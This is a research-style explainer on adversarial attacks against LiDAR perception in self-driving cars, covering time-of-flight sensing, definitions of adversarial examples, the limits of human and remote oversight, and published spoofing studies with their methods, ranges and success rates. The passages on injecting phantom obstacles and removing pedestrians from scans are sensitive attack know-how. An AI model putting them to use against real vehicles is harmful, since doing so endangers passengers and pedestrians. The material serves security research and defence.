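# Complete defences against adversarial examples for LiDAR and other non-visual sensors in self-driving cars

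## How a LiDAR-equipped car perceives the road, and what an adversarial example is

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor measures distance by sending out laser light, usually near-infrared, and detecting its reflection. Many self-driving cars carry several, alongside cameras and radar. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs, 6 radars and a set of outside microphones, with overlapping fields of view all around the car and a range of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). It has since announced the start of fully autonomous operations with this system (Waymo, 2026).

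Software turns what these sensors receive into a list of objects, which the car uses to steer and brake. The main steps use trained models, mostly neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model's output wrong about the world. In a self-driving car, the model might detect a van in an empty lane or fail to detect a van that is there. Anyone who wants to rule out such inputs must first understand the steps that lead from a pulse of light to the brakes.

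### From one laser pulse to a point cloud

Suppose a LiDAR on a car's roof fires one pulse at the back of a van ahead. The pulse lasts a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Its wavelength, as Vargas, Alsweiss and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions*, explain, is usually 905 or 1,550 nanometres. Human vision gives out at about 780, so nobody on the street sees the pulse. The van's bodywork scatters the light, and a small part of it comes back to the sensor after a time t. In that time the light has covered the distance d to the van twice, so

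d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. An echo after 267 nanoseconds means a round trip of 80 metres and a van 40 metres away. An error of one nanosecond in the timing shifts the point by 15 centimetres. Commercial sensors do a good deal better than that: *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) gives a typical accuracy of 2 to 3 centimetres for the LiDARs on vehicles from the firm Aurrigo, which corresponds to a timing error of a fifth of a nanosecond at most.

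Engineers call this method direct time of flight. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) describes it as the most popular method for cars. *Evolution of laser technology for automotive LiDAR, an industrial viewpoint* (Liang, Zhang et al., 2024), written by employees of a laser manufacturer, attributes the popularity of time of flight to its simplicity and low cost. The main rival, frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR, sends out a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily and calculates distance from the difference in frequency between outgoing and returning light.

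The timing circuit has a photodetector that turns incoming light into a voltage, a comparator that checks the voltage against a fixed threshold, and a clock that records when the voltage exceeds it. The echo is hard to detect because it is faint. Its power falls with the square of the distance, and falls further if the surface is dark or tilted or the air is hazy, while sunlight adds noise. In Guo's model, the threshold is five times the standard deviation of that noise. The model sensor detects light for 4 microseconds after each pulse, long enough for an echo to return from 600 metres. Guo calculates a 99.977 per cent probability that a reading at the limit of detectability comes from the true echo. That figure accounts for sunlight but assumes that nobody is deliberately sending pulses, and a threshold crossing doesn't show where the light came from.

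Each pulse gives only one distance, so the sensor sweeps its beam across the surroundings. The sensor knows the two angles that define each pulse's direction, and these angles and the distance locate a point in three dimensions. The points from one scan form a point cloud. Along with its three coordinates, each point usually includes the strength of the echo.

The Velodyne VLP-16, a small rotating LiDAR, stacks 16 lasers at vertical intervals of 2 degrees and fires all of them in turn every 55.3 microseconds, according to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). That is about 289,000 shots a second. At 40 metres, the rows of the scan are 1.4 metres apart, so only one or two rows hit an adult standing there, with a handful of points in each. Larger rotating sensors have up to 128 channels, according to *Multimodal Sensor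 Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (Viktor and Kiss, 2026), but their points also thin out with distance.

When a laser pulse returns no echo, the LiDAR records no point. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception in Autonomous*, note that a LiDAR system treats such a gap as the absence of an object, even when the beam passed through glass or a surface absorbed it.

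### From points to the brakes

A car can't plan a route from a bare point cloud, so a trained model called the detector turns the cloud into a list of objects, each with a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist) and a box that marks its position and size. Kim and Kaur name PointPillars, VoxelNet and SECOND as typical designs. Standard neural networks for images rely on a fixed grid of pixels. Because the points in a cloud have no grid and no particular order, many detectors begin by imposing a grid on them.

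Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, is a convenient example because it is open source. In the version that Cao and colleagues studied, the software first uses a detailed map to discard points that lie off the road. It then divides the surroundings, out to 60 metres, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells seen from above, each about 23 centimetres across. Eight numbers describe each cell, including the maximum and mean height of its points, the strength of the echoes and the number of points. A neural network takes this grid and outputs, for each cell, a probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, a confidence score, and estimates of the object's centre, height and class. The software joins cells with a probability above 0.5 into clusters, drops any cluster whose average confidence is 0.1 or less, and builds a box around the points in each remaining cluster.

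Next, a tracker links the boxes from successive scans to estimate each object's speed and heading. The classical tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be in the next scan and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. A prediction module extends the tracked paths into the future. A planning module decides whether to stop, yield or change lane, and the control system carries out the decision using the steering and brakes.

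Planning typically works from processed output rather than directly from sensor data, as Kim and Kaur point out. It therefore inherits any errors in that output. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (Viktor, 2026) gives the example of a missed pedestrian, which may disrupt both path prediction and emergency braking.

LiDAR is rarely the only input. Sensor fusion combines measurements from several kinds of sensor into one picture of the scene, and designs differ in how early they do it. Early fusion merges the raw measurements. Mid-level fusion merges features that separate networks have extracted from each sensor's data, and Viktor and Kiss describe this as the dominant choice in practical systems. Late fusion reconciles the lists of objects that each sensor's software produces separately.

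Apart from visible-light cameras, the car's other sensors also work outside the range of human senses. Radar sends out radio waves, in cars at around 24 or 77 gigahertz, and measures speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency caused by the object's motion. It works well in rain and fog but gives a coarser picture than LiDAR. Ultrasonic sensors use echoes of sound at 40 to 70 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. Sound travels at only about 340 metres a second, so an echo from a wall 2 metres away takes about 12 milliseconds to return, and the sensors are used mainly for parking. Thermal cameras detect the heat radiation that objects emit, without sending out a signal of their own, and can show a pedestrian in complete darkness. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Viktor and Kiss, 2026) gives the wavelengths they detect as 8 to 14 micrometres.

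### Adversarial examples

Attacks on trained classifiers predate the current generation of driving software. By 2004, researchers had shown that spammers could get mail past a simple filter by adding words typical of honest mail. Such attacks became famous through image recognition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts how Szegedy and an earlier group of colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly by changing it too slightly for the human eye to notice. They found these changes with an optimisation routine, described in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), that looks for the smallest change that moves the network towards a label of the attacker's choosing. The same altered picture often also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data.

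This work gave the field its usual definition. Write M for the model, x for the original input and y for its correct label. An adversarial example is then an input x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and M(x′) ≠ y.

An adversarial example is an input altered by no more than a distance ε so that the model's answer becomes wrong. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any will do. Researchers measure the distance in several ways. Goodfellow and colleagues used the largest change to any single pixel value. They kept it small because digital images often store each value in only 8 bits, and a classifier should not react to differences too small for 8 bits to record. The definition assumes that a small change does not affect the correct answer. It fits LiDAR badly because an attacker there has little reason to keep the change small.

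Their explanation of why such small changes work needs nothing more than a weighted sum. Take a model that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker shifts every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift is tiny, but they all push the same way, and the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε at 0.007 and 150,000 inputs, roughly the number of values in a small colour photograph, the sum moves by about 1,050 times the average weight. Neural networks are not linear, but their designers build them from parts that behave in nearly linear ways because these are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the weakness comes along with the convenience. Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, is

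x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and θ represents the network's parameters. The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓJ to find whether raising each input value would increase or decrease the error, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases it. With ε at 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, this method made GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. With a much larger ε of 0.25, which still leaves handwritten digits easy for people to read, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the digit images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still describes machine-learning systems as vulnerable to attack despite the progress since then.

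The gradient method requires the network's parameters. An attacker who has these, and knows how the rest of the system works, has white-box access. A black-box attacker has only limited access, perhaps just the ability to submit inputs and observe the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's official taxonomy of attacks, uses these standard terms. In practice the gap between the two is narrower than it looks, because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the result on the real target. Cao and colleagues assumed white-box access in their study, reasoning that an attacker could reverse-engineer the software.

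Attacks on LiDAR usually target whether the car detects an object, and rarely which class it assigns to the object, because a car has to stop for a van and a lorry alike. An injection attack adds points so that the car perceives an object that is not there. A removal attack suppresses or displaces points so that the car misses a real object. An attacker can do either by spoofing, which means sending the sensor a false signal that it records as a genuine measurement.

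Cao and colleagues first tried injection on Apollo by adding false points in patterns from earlier spoofing work, such as a wall, but no pattern led the detector to report an obstacle on the road. They then treated the placement of the points as an optimisation problem, as Szegedy's group had done with pixels, and searched for arrangements that the network would score as an obstacle, within the limits they had measured for a spoofing laser. The goal was a phantom about 5 metres in front of the car. In Apollo's simulator, with data from real drives, one such phantom made a moving car brake hard, and another kept a car waiting at a red light from ever moving off.

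In a removal attack, the attacker hides a real object by lowering its scores below the cut-off or by keeping its points from reaching the detector. In the second case, the planner receives a clear lane because the LiDAR system registers no object where there is no echo.

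## Why human perception gives no protection

Comparison with human vision has shaped research on adversarial examples from the start. GoogLeNet classified an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, while a person saw nothing wrong with the picture. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, suspect that this contrast drew so many researchers to the subject. It also put a human viewer into most accounts of the problem, in three roles that are easy to confuse. As a reference, the viewer supplies the correct answer, so the picture counts as a panda because people see one in it. As a constraint, the viewer limits the attacker to changes too small to notice. As an alarm, the viewer sees that something is wrong and steps in before anyone is harmed.

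Together the roles suggest an argument that human perception protects us:

1. Whatever input fools the model, a person given the same input would read it correctly.
2. An attacker has to hide the attack from people, and so can make only small changes.
3. If an attacker makes a larger change anyway, someone will notice and step in in time.
4. Therefore a car is safe once its software withstands every change too small for people to notice.

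Few authors state the whole argument, but its parts are common. Even Kim and Kaur's survey of LiDAR describes attackers as manipulating inputs in ways that humans cannot recognise. All three premises are false for LiDAR, though they are somewhat plausible for photographs.

### The person as reference

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes the first premise in its definition of an adversarial example. It assumes a ground-truth classifier g that gives every input its correct label, and it interprets g as the way a human would classify the data. The rest of the definition is the usual one, in which a small change to the input turns a right answer into a wrong one.

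People can check a model's output on a photograph because they see the same image the model receives. In a self-driving car, the passenger sees the road, while the LiDAR detector receives a point cloud. If the car brakes for a phantom van, a passenger who sees an empty lane is right about the lane but has not seen the detector's input. An engineer can see that input by plotting the point cloud on a screen.

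Suppose an attacker's laser sends back the pulses that the rear of a real van would have reflected. An engineer looking at the resulting points sees the right height and spacing and calls them a van, as the detector does. By the engineer's standard the detector has made no mistake, even though the car is braking hard for a van that isn't there. In a removal attack, the engineer sees a gap in the points that looks like an open lane.

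A rotating LiDAR typically completes about ten scans a second, which is too fast for a person to inspect each one, even for a single car. An expert who studies a point cloud after the drive may well catch a crude forgery, such as a van that hangs in the air, but by then this can only help explain a crash, not prevent it.

Several researchers have objected to the human reference on more general grounds. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, holds that the standard is correct behaviour and that human perception is at best an approximation to it, since people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) describes human judgment as a proxy for an oracle, an ideal judge that always knows the answer, and mentions the photograph of a dress whose colour people could not agree on. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*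 (2018) points out that if an adversarial example were by definition an input on which a model departs from human judgment, nobody could ever make one that fools a human. That definition would exclude the case of the engineer whom an attacker fools with a convincing van on the screen.

### The attacker's need to hide

A bystander on the pavement, two metres from someone aiming a 905-nanometre laser at passing cars, sees no light, so a pattern that adds ten false points looks the same to them as one that adds a thousand. The usual definition of an adversarial example limits the size of the perturbation to a bound ε, which many authors treat as a stand-in for what people can notice. It can't serve that purpose here, because the bystander can't see the perturbation at any size. The bystander may notice the equipment, which gives the attacker a reason to hide it but doesn't limit the number of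 false points.

LiDAR might be an odd exception, with secrecy a real constraint on most other attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked into this. More than fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly, and many of them justified the work by its importance for security. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product, service or system whose attackers work under that restriction. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

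| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change to a given original that no human could detect | None found |
| Any change to a given original that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that a person would take for genuine | A disguise that gets past a face-recognition camera and the guards beside it |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam; malware |
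| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

They found no compelling example for the first row. A subtler attack would often have suited the attacker better, because it would go undiscovered for longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker who could not manage a subtle change could make an obvious one and still succeed. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.

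The scenarios that other authors had used to justify the restriction did not support it either. The most popular was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Another was a number plate that traffic cameras misread. People can review the photographs and drivers can contest a ticket, so an attacker gains little from a plate that fools only the machine, and a spray that overexposes the photograph would work better. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also discusses the traffic sign and questions why the change would have to be imperceptible, since a system should withstand it either way.

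Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and allow that a realistic case may yet turn up, so their unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a proof. Goodfellow co-wrote the paper, so it and his lecture are not independent evidence. However, the paper does show how a defence built on the argument's conclusion can fail. The leading defence for images of handwritten digits at the time protected against changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the changes, and left the digit easy to read, the defended network got none of the images right. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle was also an effective attack, and typically took about six tries.

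Malware researchers reached a similar position independently. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) define an attack by the changes the attacker can make, the function the altered program must keep, its ability to survive automatic clean-up, and its plausibility to a human inspector. With this scheme they generated Android malware that evaded a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it, taking minutes per app. The first three criteria also apply to a spoofing laser. The equipment determines which points the attacker can add, the points must still amount to an obstacle, and they must survive filters such as Apollo's check against its map. Human plausibility does not apply, because nobody inspects the scan while the car is moving.

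The idea of an unnoticeable change seems even stranger in fraud detection. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a fraudster trying to get a $200 payment from an Android phone past a detector. There is no good way to say whether changing the amount to $201, or the phone to an iPhone, would be imperceptible, and the fraudster gains more by getting $2,000 through than $201. The paper replaces the limit on distance with a limit on cost. An attack is feasible if c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where c is what the change costs the attacker and ε is the attacker's budget. It is worth making if the gain exceeds the cost by some margin. The risk of getting caught lowers the expected gain. It seems right to treat that risk the same way in LiDAR attacks, since the chance that someone spots the equipment may deter an attacker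 without making any attack impossible.

Some researchers who work on such data still use human perception as a standard. According to *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), people notice an altered number in a table more readily than an altered pixel, though the study finds no agreed definition of imperceptibility for tables. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) stresses that most people can tell whether a picture looks altered, while judging a table takes expert knowledge. These claims can both be right, because a reader who has the original table will see that a value has changed but may not know whether the new value is suspicious. On the road, nobody has an original to compare with, because the spoofed scan is the only scan of that moment.

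An attacker may not need to hide an adversarial object from people, because they may mistake it for something ordinary. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed a rooftop shape that hides the car beneath it from a LiDAR detector. They chose the roof partly because people commonly strap furniture, canoes and bicycles there, so other drivers would see an odd piece of cargo. The shape belongs in the third row of the table, among inputs that a person would take for genuine, and a very wide range of other objects would also pass for genuine cargo.

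### Someone who could step in

People notice strange objects, but a driver who sees the cargo could help only by suspecting that its shape affects other cars' sensors, working out which approaching car is at risk, and reaching that car's operator, all within seconds.

An infrared camera would help a bystander see the attacker's laser. Many camera chips detect light at 905 nanometres once the filter in front of them is removed, though 1,550 nanometres requires a more specialised chip. But somebody has to be filming the right spot at the right moment, and the LiDARs on ordinary cars emit many flashes at the same wavelengths. A company could mount such cameras on its cars and have software monitor the images, but this alarm would be another automatic sensor that an attacker can study and try to fool, like the others.

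The passenger is better placed than the bystander and sees that the road is empty. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when a phantom object appears, and it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. It stops in 1.7 seconds. If the passenger needs a second to understand what is happening, the car has already slowed to about 21 kilometres an hour. By then the passenger may already be hurt, since emergency braking for a false object can cause injuries, as Kim and Kaur note.

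A removal attack leaves more time to react, at least in theory. If the detector misses a stationary van, a passenger has no reason to worry until the car should have begun to slow down. With gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, that point is 32 metres from the van. Hard braking can still avoid a collision until the car is 12 metres away. The car covers the 20 metres between these points in about 1.4 seconds. Some companies still put a safety driver in the car, who might brake in time with a foot near the pedal, but a passenger in the back of a robotaxi has no pedal to press.

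There is often no passenger either. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in the state with nobody on board. Passengers are also sometimes asleep. Emergency services in Austin, Texas, recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*. One passenger in Los Angeles stayed asleep for nearly an hour after a six-minute trip ended.

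Robotaxi companies also employ remote staff, but they do not keep the kind of watch that would reliably catch an attack. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistants do not monitor cars continuously. They answer specific requests from the driving software, which can accept or reject their advice. A successful attack produces a wrong output with no sign of error, so it may not trigger a request.

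There are also too few assistants to watch every car. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. By October the fleet had grown to 4,000, and the company planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

Even if remote assistants watched constantly, their responses would be delayed. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Sending an image and receiving an answer therefore takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, not counting the time the assistant needs to think. During that round trip, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 4 to 7 metres, about the distance at which Cao and colleagues placed their phantom.

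Other companies have similar arrangements. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff questioned seven American companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* and found that remote workers generally do not steer, brake or accelerate, though Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. One company reported a worst-case one-way delay of half a second, and no federal standard sets a maximum.

The companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi firm, wrote that its vehicle "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". This rule is sensible in ordinary traffic, but during an attack it could lead the car to reject correct advice, because the car can check advice only against its sensor data. A remote worker might see on the camera feed that the road is empty, and the software might overrule them because of a phantom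 obstacle. The opposite failure has already happened without an attack. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### Error measured against the physical scene

If a viewer's judgement is the wrong standard for error, we need another one. Goodfellow's preferred definition of an adversarial example requires only that the attacker intend to cause a mistake. The change need not be small and the attack need not succeed, so it makes sense to ask how often attacks fail. *SoK* (2024), a review of what attackers know about their targets, also defines adversarial examples without a viewer, using a function that gives each input its true label. For a car's sensors, the definition must also specify what that label should describe.

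Diochnos and colleagues sort the existing definitions of adversarial examples by what they compare the model's output with. Let x be the scan the sensor would have recorded without the attack, x′ the scan it actually recorded, M the model, and c the correct label of a scan, judged from the scan alone. Let s be the physical scene at the moment of the scan, and T(s) the objects actually in it. Two test cases show how the definitions differ. In one, a spoofing laser produces a phantom van that looks perfect in the scan, and the detector reports a van. In the other, the attacker throws a real mattress into the lane, and the detector correctly reports it.

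| Definition | Error if | Phantom van | Real mattress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | M(x′) ≠ M(x) | Error | Error |
| Corrupted instance | M(x′) ≠ c(x) | Error | Error |
| Error region | M(x′) ≠ c(x′) | No error | No error |
| Physical scene | M(x′) ≠ T(s) | Error | No error |

Only the comparison with the physical scene correctly counts the phantom as an error but not the mattress. The first three definitions agree when the model was originally right and the attacker's change does not affect the correct label. Slightly altered photographs meet both conditions, so the choice of definition seldom matters for them. For LiDAR, the corrupted-instance definition comes closest. It correctly classifies any attack that changes the scan but not the physical scene, and fails only when the attacker places a real object on the road.

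The scene is also a practical standard for judging errors. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes that researchers usually cannot measure error by the error-region definition, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. On a test track, the experimenter can look at the lane to see whether a van is standing in it, whatever the scan looks like. In traffic, nobody can check quickly enough. A company can use this standard to measure how often its cars fail in staged attacks, but a car cannot use it while driving.

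Diochnos and colleagues favour the error-region definition because, under it, a model that labels every input correctly has no adversarial examples. Under the two rival definitions they consider, even a perfect model can have them. The physical-scene definition has the same drawback. Suppose that a real van in one scene and a spoofing laser in another produce identical scans. A detector that works only from the scan must give the same output both times, so it is wrong in one of the two scenes, however well its makers trained it. Telling the scenes apart takes information that the scan does not contain, such as whether the sensor emitted the light it received.

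## What an attacker can do to a non-visual sensor

An attacker who need not hide from human eyes still has to get false data into the sensor. Optics and the attacker's equipment decide which false scans are possible, and these limits define the attack set, meaning everything a defender assumes the attacker can do. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, limit the attacker by what the equipment can do and not by the size of the change. Their description of an attacked scan amounts to

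x′ = x ⊕ T, with T in A,

where x is the true scan, T a set of false points, ⊕ the operation that merges the two, and A the collection of point patterns that the equipment can produce. For their own spoofing laser, aimed at a Velodyne VLP-16, A contained patterns of up to 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, at distances and heights of the attacker's choosing.

Every attacker faces some limits. A LiDAR measures distance only in the directions in which it fires, so a false point has to lie along one of those directions. Tu and colleagues object that earlier attacks, which moved points freely in software, could produce point clouds that no LiDAR would record. A false point also tends to replace the real one in the same direction, so an attacker who adds a phantom van also removes some of the points from whatever is behind it.

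Other limits depend on the attacker's device: how many points it can add, over how wide an angle, from how far away, and whether it can follow a moving car. These limits have changed a great deal in ten years. A guarantee covers only the attacks in its attack set, so a defence designed for the spoofing lasers of 2019 may offer no guarantee against later ones.

### Laser spoofing from 2015 to 2023

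Petit and colleagues showed in 2015 that an attacker could create false points in a LiDAR's output by sending its own laser pulses back from another position. The replayed pulses arrived late, so the false points always appeared farther away than the attacker. Two years later, Shin and colleagues showed that false points could also appear closer than the attacking device. The sensor fired at regular intervals, so they could time a false pulse to match one of its next shots.

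In 2019 Cao and colleagues used false LiDAR points to make Apollo detect obstacles that did not exist. Ordinary optimisation succeeded in only 30 per cent of cases because it often got stuck on arrangements of points that were better than similar ones but not good enough. Sampling widely separated starting positions and optimising from those raised the success rate to about 75 per cent.

A pattern of 60 points, 8 degrees wide, could be detected as a car a few metres ahead, even though a real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points and spans about 15 degrees. Sun and colleagues traced this to two situations in which a real car returns few points: when it is far away, and when another vehicle hides most of it. A detector has to recognise cars in both situations, but it does not check whether distance or an obstruction explains the missing points.

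They tested this with KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings widely used to train and compare detectors. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 metres away, and moved each set to a spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the LiDAR, with nothing in between. Three detectors of different designs still reported a car every time, even for a car with only 38 points. In 99.5 per cent of cases, the detectors' confidence changed by less than 10 per cent for the hidden cars and less than 7.5 per cent for the distant ones.

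An attacker can therefore copy the points of a sparsely scanned car from a recording, or compute them from a computer model of a car, without knowing anything about the network. Sun and colleagues inserted such patterns into recorded scans, and those with more than 60 points fooled all three detectors over 80 per cent of the time. Their laser equipment could reproduce only two patterns with fine control, one of 140 points and one of 47. They recorded both in the laboratory and inserted them into the KITTI scans, where they succeeded 75 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the detector. They did not try to aim the laser at a moving car.

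*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, surveyed the range of each physical attack. Petit's group had attacked from 1 metre away, and Shin's and Sun's groups from 5 metres. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) extended the range to 15 metres and could both inject and remove objects, but the attackers aimed by hand while keeping pace with the target. Another removal attack from 2023 automatically tracked a car at 5 kilometres an hour.

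The number of points an attacker could place also grew. The limit of 200 points was realistic in 2020, but *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the best laser attack on the VLP-16 at somewhat under 3,000. Sun and colleagues had thought that if an attacker could place around 1,500 points the way a real car would reflect them, no detector could tell the difference, and the car should brake.

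*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) distinguishes first-generation LiDARs such as the VLP-16 from newer models, many of which fire their laser pulses at random intervals. An attacker who cannot predict the next pulse cannot put a false point in a chosen place. Some newer models also use pulse fingerprinting, which marks each outgoing pulse so that the sensor can recognise that pulse's reflection. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, as Sato and colleagues note, and protection against attackers was a side effect.

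Random timing works well against injection, but removal needs far less precision. The attacker only has to spoil the true measurement, and the false point can end up anywhere.

### A car at 60 kilometres an hour

Sato and colleagues published their own attack at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2025. They wanted to know whether spoofing could endanger a car at normal speed, which nobody had shown. One obstacle was finding the LiDAR on the car's roof. Earlier systems looked for it with an ordinary camera, which worked at 5 metres but failed at 10 in a comparison with both devices stationary. Sato and colleagues instead looked for the infrared light that a LiDAR must emit to work. This method found three different models in at least 90 per cent of attempts at every distance tested, up to 20 metres indoors. On the road, the system could aim at an approaching car from 110 metres.

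Two removal attacks can hide an object from a LiDAR. The first, high-frequency removal, floods the sensor with pulses without trying to synchronise with it. False readings displace the real echoes, and the object's points scatter or vanish. Random timing does not stop this attack, but fingerprinting largely does. On two sensors with fingerprinting, it never removed more than about 20 per cent of the points, though it defeated a third sensor with weaker fingerprinting. The second attack is an adaptive version that concentrates its pulses on the moments when the LiDAR is scanning the object. With the equipment stationary, it removed 100 per cent of the points on one of the first two sensors and 96 per cent on the other, within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

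The road tests took place on a private road. For the high-speed runs, a licensed driver drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof past a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane for safety. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 kilometres an hour. In separate tests, a small vehicle drove itself using Autoware, a popular open-source driving system.

| Goal | Sensor | Top speed and driver | Detector | Result at top speed |
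|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | Livox Horizon, without fingerprinting | 60 km/h, human | Trained model from the sensor's maker | 96% success at 20–30 m, 100% at 30–70 m |
| Hide a pedestrian | Hesai AT128, with fingerprinting | 60 km/h, human | PointPillars, from Apollo | 50% at 20–30 m, 87% at 30–40 m, 100% at 40–70 m |
| Inject a wall | Velodyne VLP-32c, predictable timing | 60 km/h, human | None; the researchers counted points | About 1,000 false points at 20–30 m |
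| Hide a mock car | Velodyne VLP-32c | 5 km/h, Autoware | Geometric clustering | Collision |
| Inject a wall | Velodyne VLP-32c | 15 km/h, Autoware | Geometric clustering | Car stopped for as long as the attack lasted |

The study's headline figure of at least 96 per cent success down to 20 metres comes from the first row. Sato and colleagues chose 20 metres because it is the braking distance at 60 kilometres an hour, excluding reaction time. Each second of delay adds 17 metres, so a car that first detects a pedestrian standing in its lane at 20 metres will hit them. Higher speed did not weaken the attack, and at close range it succeeded more often at 60 kilometres an hour than at 10.

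The figure rests on few measurements, though. A car at that speed covers the stretch from 30 to 20 metres in 0.6 seconds, or about six scans at ten a second. Four runs give roughly 24 scans, so 96 per cent means the detector found the pedestrian in about one of them. Whether one detection would have made a car brake depends on its tracker and planner, which the test did not include.

The second row is harder to interpret because, even without an attack, the detector working from the AT128 found the pedestrian in only 49 per cent of scans at 20 to 30 metres and 53 per cent at 30 to 40. If the success rate counts every scan in which the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack made no difference at 20 to 30 metres. The attack clearly worked beyond 50 metres, where the detector found the pedestrian every time without it and never with it at 60 kilometres an hour. Sato and colleagues attribute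 the attack's lower success at close range mainly to scans in which their system failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not fire. They expect better reception, or firing on a prediction of the sensor's next scan, would fix this.

In the Autoware test, the target was an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of it. With the attack, the software's display switched from following an object to driving forward, and the vehicle ran into the dummy. This was the first time LiDAR spoofing had made a vehicle controlled by real driving software crash. The test took place at night, and at low speed to avoid damage. Autoware detected objects by grouping neighbouring points by distance alone, without a neural network, so the crash is not evidence that an attacker fooled a trained model. That may make it more worrying, because improving the model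 doesn't help if the points never reach it.

No single test combined high speed, a sensor with fingerprinting and a car that drove itself. Sato and colleagues think it very likely that the crash would also happen at higher speeds. Their road results support this for older sensors and for newer ones without fingerprinting, but the case is weaker for sensors with fingerprinting, given the results at 20 to 40 metres.

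The tests also assumed a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height, because the system aimed only from side to side. It tracked one LiDAR, though many cars carry several. Sato and colleagues reply that an attacker could bring several devices, and that only one LiDAR probably covers each part of the scene, because overlapping sensors interfere with each other. They acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that use LiDAR for automated driving.

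### Attacks without a laser

Guesmi and Shafique count reflective objects and specially shaped objects as attacks separate from spoofing. The attacker uses these objects to change the scene, while the sensor works correctly and receives only light it emitted.

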